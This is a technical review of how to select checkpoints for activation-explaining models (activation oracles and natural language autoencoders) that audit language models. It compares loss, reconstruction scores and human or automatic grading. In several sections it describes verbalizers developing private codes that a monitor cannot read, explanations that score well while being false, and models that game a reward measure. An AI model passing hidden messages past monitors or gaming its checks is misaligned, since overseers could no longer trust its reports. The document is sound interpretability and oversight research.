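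The researchers write that they don't know why the two losses are so close. One possible reason is that both sets of descriptions share a format, use the same stock phrases about genre and sentence structure, and quote the last word. An invented detail may also be about as hard to predict as a real one. The false descriptions still depended on the snippet, so the right activation would help a verbalizer predict them. A wide gap between the losses on correct and randomised summaries would therefore not prove that the summaries were true either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this gap to set their scaling constant.

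The ordinary NLA's results are also worrying. About four in five of the claims its verbalizer learned to generate were implausible, even though Claude saw the snippet when it wrote the references. Reinforcement learning then reduced the plausible share by almost two thirds, so the warm-start checkpoint was more truthful than the final one. In three other NLA runs, Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models, since this experiment used a small target model and little data.

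A gentler version of the experiment shows how a loss could penalise an improvement. Claude ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbalizer learned to do the same. During reinforcement learning, the sentence vanished within 100 of about 780 rounds. It had used up part of the 150-token limit on explanations, and because it never changed, it couldn't help a reconstructor tell one activation from another.

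Suppose each description has 100 other tokens with an average loss of 1.39, and the Carthage sentence adds ten tokens that the verbalizer predicts almost perfectly. The average loss falls to 1.26, although the sentence contains no true information about the target. When reinforcement learning removes the sentence, the loss on the same references rises steeply because the verbalizer gives those ten tokens very little probability.

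Training removed irrelevant material much more easily than false material. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of its descriptions, only 0.6 per cent of explanations still mentioned the city after 200 rounds. The NLA that started from false descriptions still made implausible claims more than 99 per cent of the time at the end of training. Its falsehoods varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to use them.

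### Errors in ordinary labels

Ordinary labels contain mistakes too, even when nobody falsifies them deliberately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to be active on a particular kind of text, such as city names. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler parts. The reference labels were automatically written descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online database of features.

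Li and colleagues scored descriptions of 1,550 held-out features in two ways. An LLM judge rated how similar each description was to the reference label. Separately, a model called a simulator used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and they measured the correlation with its real activity. The second score does not compare the description with the label. Both are on a scale where 100 is perfect:

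| Source of the descriptions | Similarity to the labels | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Explainer built on Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Explainer built on Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Explainer built on Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| The reference labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

Two of these explainers predicted the features' activity better than the labels they had learned from. The explainer whose descriptions were most similar to the labels had a lower simulator score than the one built on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose descriptions were three points less similar. Both differences are probably real, since the standard errors are below one point. Similarity was still useful for identifying the weakest explainer, which came last on both measures. However, these explainers have different base models and are not checkpoints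 of one run, and the judge's similarity rating is only a stand-in for the loss.

An explainer can be more accurate than its training labels when their errors are scattered. If features of a certain kind have the correct label 70 per cent of the time and various wrong labels otherwise, the correct label is the most probable, and greedy decoding will produce it every time.

Systematic labelling errors are worse because a model can learn them. Suppose a labeller makes the same kind of mistake on three features in ten. A checkpoint that has learned to repeat it gives every reference label a probability of 0.9, for a mean loss of 0.11 nats per label. A checkpoint that describes every feature correctly gives 0.9 to the correct labels and 0.02 to the wrong ones, for a mean loss of 1.25, so selecting by loss would choose the checkpoint that repeats the mistakes.

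Li and colleagues also examined 100 outputs the judge scored 0 for similarity. They attributed 43.5 per cent of these failures to poor labels, 11 per cent to the judge, and 18 per cent to features that are active too rarely to describe well. Only about 27 per cent were plain errors by the explainer. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but the reference label was for technical computing terms.

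These were the worst-scoring outputs, so poor labels are probably less common in the dataset as a whole. But they still matter for choosing checkpoints because they add most to the loss of checkpoints that assign high probability to the correct description.

### Vague answers and missing information

An explainer can learn to be vague or to guess even when its reference answers are true. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the LatentQA dataset, the source of the system-prompt questions in the original AO recipe, encourages both. It contains specific questions about complicated prompts, and they think the activations often lack the answers.

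If the activation lacks information that the reference includes, an explainer minimises its loss by guessing. Suppose every reference names the user's city, ten cities are equally common, and the activation contains no information about the city. The lowest possible loss on that word is ln 10, about 2.30 nats, which a checkpoint reaches by giving each city a probability of 0.1. A checkpoint that outputs "unclear" half the time and divides the rest of its probability equally among the cities has a loss of ln 20, about 3.00 nats. The first checkpoint has the lower loss, but it always names a city and is wrong nine times out of ten, while the second makes half as many false claims.

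Bauer and colleagues built a replacement dataset from the target model's own chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain into two parts and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

They tested the change on AObench, their suite of 11 tests for activation oracles, which includes finding a secret word, predicting a hidden number and giving a specific account of the target's reasoning. Scores are adjusted so that guessing gets 0. Replacing LatentQA by itself raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310 over three training runs, the largest gain from any single step in their recipe. With all their changes, the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new oracle also hallucinated more at first, by their measure. They attribute this to it making more specific claims,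 which a judge could find false.

Comparing losses could not have shown which dataset was better, because the two losses would measure fit to different texts. Vague reference answers are also easier to predict. If every answer in a dataset said that the assistant was being helpful, a checkpoint could reach a loss close to zero without giving an auditor any information.

Rewarding true claims directly doesn't avoid the problem. Bazzani and Mossing continued three NLA runs for 50 rounds beyond their original 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, using an LLM judge to reward claims it could verify as true and penalise those it could verify as false. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate, and only a test of steering sensitivity showed a clear drop. But when they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.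 A team that selected checkpoints only by the share of true claims could also end up favouring vague explanations, since a model can raise that share by saying less.

### Answers that hardly need the activation

Even specific, accurate references can be poor targets for a loss if the explainer can work them out from its prompt. Li and colleagues measured this in a second task, where Qwen3-8B predicted the results of activation patching on itself. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one text, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaces some of its activations with those from another, "Rome is the capital of". The researcher then checks whether the model's answer changes. The explainer receives the first text, the location of the change and the new activation, and must predict the outcome.

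The trained explainer got the outcome exactly right in 64.0 per cent of cases. A version that Li and colleagues trained without the activation did so in 59.9 per cent, and an untrained model in 5.0 per cent. Training without the activation therefore produced about 93 per cent of the improvement. The prompts listed the possible answers, and the team had balanced the data between changed and unchanged outcomes, so an explainer could learn to guess well from the text.

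These figures are accuracies, but a loss would have the same weakness. Two checkpoints that use the activation equally well could differ by more than four points just because one has learned more about the prompts. Evaluators need a control for text inversion, such as a text-only baseline, to tell whether a checkpoint has become better at using the activation or has learned more about the prompts.

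Context prediction has a similar problem. Bauer and colleagues point out that an oracle can often predict the next words of a web page from the preceding text, with little information about what the target model is "thinking". They report that loss on this task falls very reliably with more training, but warn that the oracle may only be learning surface statistics, with no real improvement on their tests. They base this warning on their experience training many oracles and don't give figures for it.

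A combined loss can hide the problem, since context prediction supplies most of the answer tokens in the original AO mixture. If its share is 80 per cent, and its loss falls by 0.10 nats while the loss on all other answers rises by 0.30, the total change is

$$0.8 \times (-0.10) + 0.2 \times 0.30 = -0.02$$

The overall loss has improved, although the oracle has become noticeably worse at the questions.

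Context prediction is still a useful training task. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples for Qwen3-8B. One contained only system-prompt questions and yes/no questions, while 60 per cent of the other was context prediction. The oracle trained on the mixed set did better on most tests, despite having seen far fewer questions, and training on the full million examples improved it further. Learning to predict nearby text seems to teach an oracle to read activations, but getting better at predicting text does not necessarily make it better at answering questions.

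### Comparing recipes for activation oracles

Researchers have reported both loss and test results for a few changes to the AO recipe. These results compare separate training runs with different designs, so they are only indirect evidence for choosing between checkpoints of one run.

The clearest evidence in favour of the loss comes from an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who compared adding the activation after the oracle's first layer with adding it after the second. On Llama-3.3-70B, adding it after the second layer gave a training loss about 10 per cent lower, and the oracle did better on all three tests, by 1 to 11 per cent. The largest gain was on a test where the target follows a secret instruction encoded in its prompt and the oracle has to identify that instruction.

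Both versions learned from the same references and differed only in how the activation reached the oracle. The lower loss therefore probably means that the oracle received more information from the activation, which is also what an auditor needs. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the choice of layer made no significant difference to the loss, and Karvonen and colleagues did not compare test scores, so all the evidence here that loss and test scores agree comes from one model.

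By the same reasoning, an oracle should become more useful when it receives activations from several layers at once. In their abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bauer and colleagues list this among their preliminary negative results because the extra layers reduced training loss without substantially improving performance on their tests. In the full paper, however, they report that feeding in layers 21 to 25 improved the AObench score by 0.05, compared with 0.025 for moving from layer 18 to layer 22 alone.

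The two accounts are compatible if 0.05 doesn't count as substantial. Their full set of changes raised the score by 0.191, and they write that a single layer at about 65 per cent of the model's depth provides most of the benefit of several layers. Part of the fall in loss may reflect better prediction of nearby text, since several layers give the oracle more evidence about the words around the activation, but neither account includes a test of this explanation.

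Learning rates provide mixed evidence on whether lower loss makes an explainer more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Gemma-2-9B at six rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003. With the full training set, results on four tests were fairly similar at the five lower rates. The highest rate gave worse results and a much higher training loss, so comparing losses would have ruled it out.

Oracles trained only on system-prompt questions were far less stable across learning rates. One test used target models trained to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, while denying knowing the user's gender. The oracle had to identify which gender the target assumed. Its accuracy was 91 per cent at the best learning rate and 65 per cent at the second best. With swings this large, a team would want test results for each setting, even if the losses were close.

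The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was also sensitive to the learning rate. Sometimes its results on yes/no questions improved while those on open-ended questions got worse, or the reverse. Karvonen and colleagues chose a learning rate that was not the best for classification, and they give this as the reason for the oracle's rather low classification scores.

A single average loss can't show that one skill has improved while another has declined. In the mixture for the open models, yes/no answers make up about 4 per cent of the answer tokens if context-prediction passages have up to 20 tokens. A large drop in yes/no performance could therefore barely change the average loss, even though it would matter to an auditor who mainly wants to ask yes/no questions.

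### Evidence from within a training run

Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids some of the difficulties above, because they share the same recipe and references. None of these studies ranks the checkpoints of a single oracle run by both held-out loss and success at auditing. The closest evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used checkpoints as starting points for further training.

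Four checkpoints of the NLA verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 were each fine-tuned into an activation oracle on the dataset of Pan and colleagues. All four oracles beat one fine-tuned directly from Opus 4.6. But checkpoints with more reinforcement learning did not consistently produce better oracles, and the oracle from the warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat those from later checkpoints. Simply rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction, so some of the differences between the four may be due to phrasing.

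They also trained copies of Opus 4.6 on context prediction, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, before the same fine-tuning. The resulting oracles were often as good as those built from the NLA and took less compute to train. On the CoT Hints test, however, the oracles trained on 2 and 3 million sequences ignored the question and still tried to reproduce the text before the activation, as they had learned to do before fine-tuning.

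Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't compare these results with the context-prediction losses. If the loss fell with more data, as Bauer and colleagues found, the copies trained on 2 and 3 million sequences had the lowest losses before fine-tuning. In that case, choosing the starting point by loss would have produced an oracle that did not answer the question on this test. Reading a few of its answers would make the failure obvious.

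Bauer and colleagues found that most of the improvement on their tests came in the first 10 per cent of training. If the loss kept falling after that, selecting by loss would favour later checkpoints even though test results hardly changed. This would do little harm, but it would also give little help in choosing among them.

Some teams keep the last checkpoint. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that trained for 4,500 steps on a mixture with 37.5 per cent context prediction, and evaluates only the final checkpoint. By then the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its initial value. The lower rate should reduce the kind of variation between neighbouring checkpoints that Block and colleagues found, but it would not correct a habit the oracle learned from the references.

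The order of the training tasks can also make a late checkpoint worse. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on one group of tasks after another, it forgot the tasks outside the current group. The loss on the current tasks could have kept improving as this happened. Bauer and colleagues recommend drawing at least 10 per cent of the data at every stage from other tasks. Measuring held-out loss separately for each task could reveal this forgetting early.

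## Reconstruction scores as an alternative to likelihood

An NLA's FVE scores text that the verbalizer generated by itself, so unlike held-out loss, it needs no reference answers or true prefixes. If an early mistake makes the rest of the explanation less informative, FVE falls. It also needs no human or LLM judge.

The reconstruction score is available only for NLAs. An activation oracle has no reconstructor, and its answer to a single question would rarely contain enough information to rebuild much of an activation.

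FVE can also mislead, because any text that the reconstructor can decode raises the score, whether or not the text is true, readable or useful to an auditor.

### How false or useless text can score well

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from an explanation. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "test" where it should write "real use", and the reverse. Call this swap σ. If the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading an explanation *z*, its output is

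$$\mathrm{AR}(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

FVE stays the same, even though every claim about testing in the explanations is now false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar point, that a sentence can single out an activation and still describe it wrongly. The plain-English warm start and the penalty for drifting from it make a complete swap unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller ones.

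FVE also depends most on whatever accounts for most of the variation between activations. Suppose this variation splits into uncorrelated parts at right angles to each other. If part *k* accounts for a share *s* of the variance, and the reconstructor recovers a fraction *r* of that part, then

$$\mathrm{FVE} = \sum_k s_k r_k$$

In this invented example, two checkpoints differ in what their explanations convey:

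| Part of the activation | Share of variance | Recovered, checkpoint A | Recovered, checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last few words of the text | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Topic | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Genre and style | 19% | 60% | 60% |
| Whether the target thinks it is in a test | 1% | 90% | 0% |
| FVE | | 0.73 | 0.77 |

B has the higher FVE, but only A would help an auditor who wants to know whether the target recognises tests.

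In practice, the last few words seem to account for much of the score. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations from the last 12 tokens of the source text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from those 12 positions reached about 0.8. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline NLA, though this did not clearly hurt its results on the auditing tests.

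In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, which is about the last token. The NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 using full descriptions. An auditor normally has the transcript already, so explanations that mostly restate its last words could have a high FVE and still tell the auditor very little new.

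### Anthropic's results over training

Despite these weaknesses, explanations became more informative as FVE rose in Anthropic's own tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 through training and tested checkpoints on five tasks with known answers. In one task, the target reads about 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option in each, and a grader must tell from the explanation whether the marked options are correct. Scores on all five tasks rose with FVE for all three models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent.

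The relationship between FVE and test performance held within each run but not between target models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the targets may explain some of this, but a team still couldn't use FVE to decide which of these NLAs was most informative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden coding, in which the verbalizer passes information to the reconstructor through features of the text that a reader wouldn't notice. They altered explanations without changing their meaning and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused small drops, which did not grow over training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove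 information.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score here is the cosine similarity between the true and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
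| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Both sets of results make it unlikely that these NLAs rely mainly on codes in punctuation or exact phrasing. But paraphrasing can't reveal a code in the meaning itself. If a verbalizer writes "market" whenever the text is about a forest, a good paraphrase will still mention a market, and the reconstructor can still decode that as a forest.

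A better test for that kind of code is to run the explanations through a different reconstructor. Denamganaï did this for two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs, never trained with this verbalizer, picked out true accounts of a conversation just as well as the original one. For Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better when the accounts kept their original wording, a sign that the two had developed some private conventions.

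As FVE rose in the runs for the Claude models, writing quality fell steadily and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In some early experiments without a warm start, the explanations became garbled as FVE rose. Selecting by FVE in those runs would have picked the less readable checkpoint.

In Zhang and Turner's small Qwen run and in three runs by Lek and colleagues, false claims became more common. Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. Its correlation with FVE over training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Within each of these three runs, then, checkpoints with higher FVE usually had worse text. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, because any two quantities that both rise during a run will correlate strongly.

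When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true ones harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which gave some reason to expect that training would favour true claims. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records and the explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The name is wrong, but it still helps the reconstructor because it points to Korean history. A verbalizer may therefore get more reward for a close guess at an uncertain detail than for leaving the detail out.

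A result from Anthropic's auditing game also suggests that the best checkpoint for a given audit may come before the end of training. The target model's hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in reward models. Mentions of this theme in the explanations generally increased during training, but they spiked around the midpoint, and the researchers could not explain why. They counted mentions by matching strings, so the spike may be noise.

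### Auditing skills that rise and then fall

Bazzani and Mossing provide the most direct evidence on whether FVE can guide checkpoint selection, because they tracked many auditing skills through the same runs. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with their baseline recipe and three variants, each with three random seeds, for a total of twelve runs of 500 iterations. The variants add activations from 28 layers, a weighted summary of earlier positions, or averages over windows of up to 256 tokens.

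They designed several of the tests around information that the target has but can't easily report. For example, Qwen3-8B usually guessed the period of a book excerpt more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the excerpt itself. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 iterations, but after that they went in different directions:

| Test | What the explanations should reveal | After iteration 100 |
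|---|---|---|
| Historical period | In which of three eras someone wrote a book excerpt | Declined |
| MATH | A plausible method behind an answer given without written working | Declined |
| Secret word | The word that the target is hiding | Rose for most of training |
| Steering | A concept that the researchers added to the activations | Rose for most of training |
| Blog author's age | Which of three age groups the author belongs to | No further gain |
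| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No further gain |

The reconstruction reward kept improving as the historical-period and MATH scores declined. A team selecting by FVE would have chosen a late checkpoint, which would have been good for finding secret words but poor for learning how the target solves math problems.

The trajectories are averages over all twelve runs, so a single run could peak at a different time. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test items, not variation between runs. The MATH judge checks only for a plausible method, so the score could fall because the explanations mention fewer methods, even if they describe the target's real reasoning no less accurately.

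Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might be missing from the explanations. One is that the activations don't contain it. The scores for author's age and hint influence stopped improving early, and changing the recipe did not affect them. Even Claude Opus 4.8, reading the posts themselves, was much worse at judging an author's age than at judging historical period or native language. For hints, they cite a study in which several tools that read activations did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

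Denamganaï's results count against this explanation in the case of hints. On two other target models, a simple linear classifier could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, so at least in those models the verbalizer omitted information that the activation contained.

Alternatively, the activations may contain the information but training may not reward reporting it, as Bazzani and Mossing propose for historical period and MATH. Space in an explanation is limited, so a detail that helps reconstruction only slightly can be left out in favor of one that helps more, as in the invented table above. The reconstructor also has to rebuild only the layer-24 activation, so training may not reward describing information from other layers or positions. Consistent with this, adding the summary of earlier positions to the verbalizer's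 input improved the historical-period score, but scores still generally declined.

Finally, training may reward the verbalizer for reporting information that it hasn't yet learned to report. This would fit the secret-word and steering scores, which were still rising late in training. For these skills, more training or a better optimiser should help.

A team could test the first two possible causes by training a linear classifier on the same activations. If the classifier identifies the historical period accurately but the explanations from later checkpoints do not, the activations contain the information and the verbalizer has stopped reporting it. The target's weights don't change while an NLA trains, so the activations can't have lost the information between two checkpoints, and missing information is unlikely to explain a falling score.

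Anthropic's tests may have shown steadier improvement because their answers are mostly in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. Information about the text is also the easiest kind for a reconstructor to use. But Bazzani and Mossing's hint test is about how the target would have behaved without the hint, which the transcript doesn't state.

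### An audit of individual claims

Dingeto tested whether a good reconstruction depends on an explanation's specific claims. The method replaces one claim with a false alternative, such as a different name, and passes the edited text through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction score falls by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning the reconstruction depends on it.

In the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (4.2 per cent at the lowest threshold and 1.6 per cent at the highest), although the explanations had an average score of 0.84. Dingeto concludes that the explanations score well by conveying the gist of the text, and that most specific details could change without affecting the score much.

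The 2 per cent is a lower bound. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Explanations also often repeat the same information in several places, so a claim can matter without any single edit showing it. One language model that Dingeto tried for writing the edits often changed more than the intended claim, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The published figures come from a model whose edits were valid 99.3 per cent of the time.

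Explanations can also score well through private codes. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a fixed template, so the truth of every claim was known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94 but put Mia at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstructor relied on both false words. Changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

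Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto confirmed them by switching to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the kinds of detail that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. These are toy models with small vocabularies, so the result shows that ordinary NLA training can produce codes, but it does not show how common they are in large models.

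### Training the target to be easier to read

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead of the NLA. Researchers first choose the information they want to be able to check. During the target's training, they add small linear predictors that must recover this information from its activations:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{language-modelling loss} + w \times \text{predictor loss}$$

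The weight *w* sets how much the target must change to make the information easy to recover. After training, a new linear classifier, called a probe, checks whether the information is there.

In the toy stories, new NLAs trained on RECAP targets stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Dingeto then tried the method on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 64 common words as the chosen information. The NLA had to state which of them had occurred in the last 64 tokens:

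| | Ordinary target | RECAP target |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| How well a probe separates true claims from false ones (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The share of true words was seven times higher with RECAP, while the reconstruction score was only 0.05 higher. The two NLAs describe different targets, so this is not a comparison of checkpoints, but it shows that reconstruction scores may differ little even when the share of true words differs greatly.

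More than half of the stated words were still false, so the probe was more reliable than the explanation. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaces a true word with a false one while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The adversary avoided about 87 per cent of the drop in score that a random false word would cause. The probe still separated true words from false ones on the RECAP target, with an AUC of 0.95, but was no better than chance on the ordinary target.

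The method barely affects language-modelling loss when the list of chosen information is short. With 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero, and with 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The benefit mostly disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, so they have to stay in use for at least part of the time. RECAP also gave no advantage for words outside the list, so it wouldn't help an auditor find an unexpected goal unless someone had thought to include it. A team also can't apply the method to a target that has already finished training.

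### Changing the reward

It would be simpler to keep the target as it is and reward the verbalizer differently. Dingeto tried two training methods that rewarded grounded claims directly, and both raised the measure they were optimising without improving results on the independent audit. The verbalizers had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed what the measure counted. But Bazzani and Mossing's factuality reward worked when they used it briefly at the end of training.

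A smaller change is to remove the logarithm from the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally took the logarithm of the reconstruction error because a few unusually long activation vectors in Gemma-3-27B produced very large errors. Their current method scales all activations to the same length, so this reason no longer applies. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered some test results, but the text was much better written at the same FVE. Two NLAs with equal FVE can therefore differ clearly in quality.

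Lek and colleagues replaced the reward altogether. They start from a gap in the usual one. For activations *H* of length 1, the smallest expected squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from an explanation *z*, if its output must also have length 1, is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[H \mid z]\rVert$$

The smallest possible reconstruction error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The smallest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

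Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" in the explanation to identify it as "right". The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels, so an explanation can earn reward by narrowing down the possibilities even when their average stays the same.

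Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three target models. Classification accuracy measures how well an LLM judge can answer questions about the source text from the explanation alone. A second judge checks the claims against the text:

| Target | Reward | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
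| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

False and unsupported claims became less common in all three models, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the explanations probably hadn't just become vaguer. However, the new explanations for Qwen and Apertus were slightly worse at showing whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Lek and colleagues also warn that technical differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

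The evidence justifies trying Flow-NLA on larger models, but between 61 and 73 per cent of the claims the judge could check were still unsupported or contradicted. The reward still comes from predicting activations, so a false claim can raise the reward if it helps the reconstructor.

### FVE as a checkpoint score

In Anthropic's runs, FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Selecting by a score that rises throughout a run nearly always means keeping the last checkpoint. FVE therefore gives no information about when to stop, which is the main decision once some auditing skills have started to decline.

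Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is more useful early in training. Its rise after the warm start came with real gains in Anthropic's tests, and Bazzani and Mossing's scores all rose steeply at first. A checkpoint with an FVE far below its neighbours' has probably gone wrong, but a high FVE doesn't show that a checkpoint is sound, since FVE also rose with garbled text and with Zhang and Turner's deliberately false descriptions.

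FVE also scores the verbalizer and reconstructor together, and both change between checkpoints, so it can rise because the reconstructor has improved, even if the explanations are no better. Scoring every checkpoint with the same reconstructor avoids this, but a reconstructor from early in training will be biased towards text like that it learned from. Lek and colleagues measured this kind of specialisation in a Flow-NLA run. Over the first 200 updates, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on explanations from update 200, but by only 5.7 on explanations from the start.

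A practical compromise is to report two scores for each checkpoint, one from its own reconstructor and one from an independent reconstructor that has never trained on the verbalizer's output. If the first keeps rising while the second stalls, the verbalizer may be developing a private code, or its style may just have moved away from the text the independent reconstructor was trained on. Comparing a sample of the explanations with their source texts would help distinguish these two cases. For their own comparison, Lek and colleagues chose the checkpoint whose explanations were most useful for answering questions about the text and the target's behaviour, rather than selecting by FVE.

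## How far automatic scores of generated text agree with human readers

Grading an activation oracle's generated answers avoids the problems of teacher forcing, as FVE does for NLAs, but it requires an outside grader, which can be a word-matching formula, a person or an LLM judge. All three make errors, and some of these errors favour one checkpoint over another.

### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic graders count the words that an output shares with a reference answer. BLEU, which comes from translation research, is

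$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also appear in the reference, *c* is the output's length in words, and *r* is the reference's length in words. The first factor lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE is a family of scores used mainly for summaries. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output.

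Suppose the reference answer is "The model thinks that this conversation is not a test".

| Explainer's answer | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model thinks that this conversation is not a test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model thinks that this conversation is a test | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| It believes it is talking to a real user | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Dropping "not" reverses the meaning, yet the false answer keeps most of its score. The last answer is true but scores almost zero. A 100-word answer that matched the reference except for the missing "not" would still have a BLEU score of 0.97.

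*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) measured how well automatic scores of generated text match human ratings. The researchers collected 2,460 outputs from three systems that turn structured data about restaurants and hotels into sentences. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality, and the researchers compared the median ratings with 21 automatic scores.

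No score correlated even moderately with the human ratings. The highest correlation for a word-matching score was 0.30, and the highest overall was 0.33, for the number of words per sentence. The researchers also checked whether ranking two outputs for the same input by word-matching score gave the same order as the human ratings, counting ties as a possible result. The order matched in 31 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 45 per cent for random numbers. In one example, people gave full marks to "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", but its word-matching scores averaged only 1.4 out of 6 because the reference was "the donatello has internet".

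The correlations were weak partly because the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other, and no score can correlate strongly with noisy ratings. The scores also matched the ratings more closely for bad text. Correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 among outputs rated low for informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 among the rest. Word matching might therefore help detect a checkpoint that has broken down, but it's a poor way to choose between two working checkpoints.

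### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

Automatic scores agreed with human ratings more closely when averaged over a system's output than for single sentences. On all three datasets, the system whose text shared more words with the references also had the higher average rating for informativeness. Novikova and colleagues conclude that the metrics can support system development, although each dataset had only two systems, so this part of their evidence consists of three comparisons. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also reports low correlations for single sentences and argues that how good a metric looks depends strongly on whether it is tested on sentences or systems.

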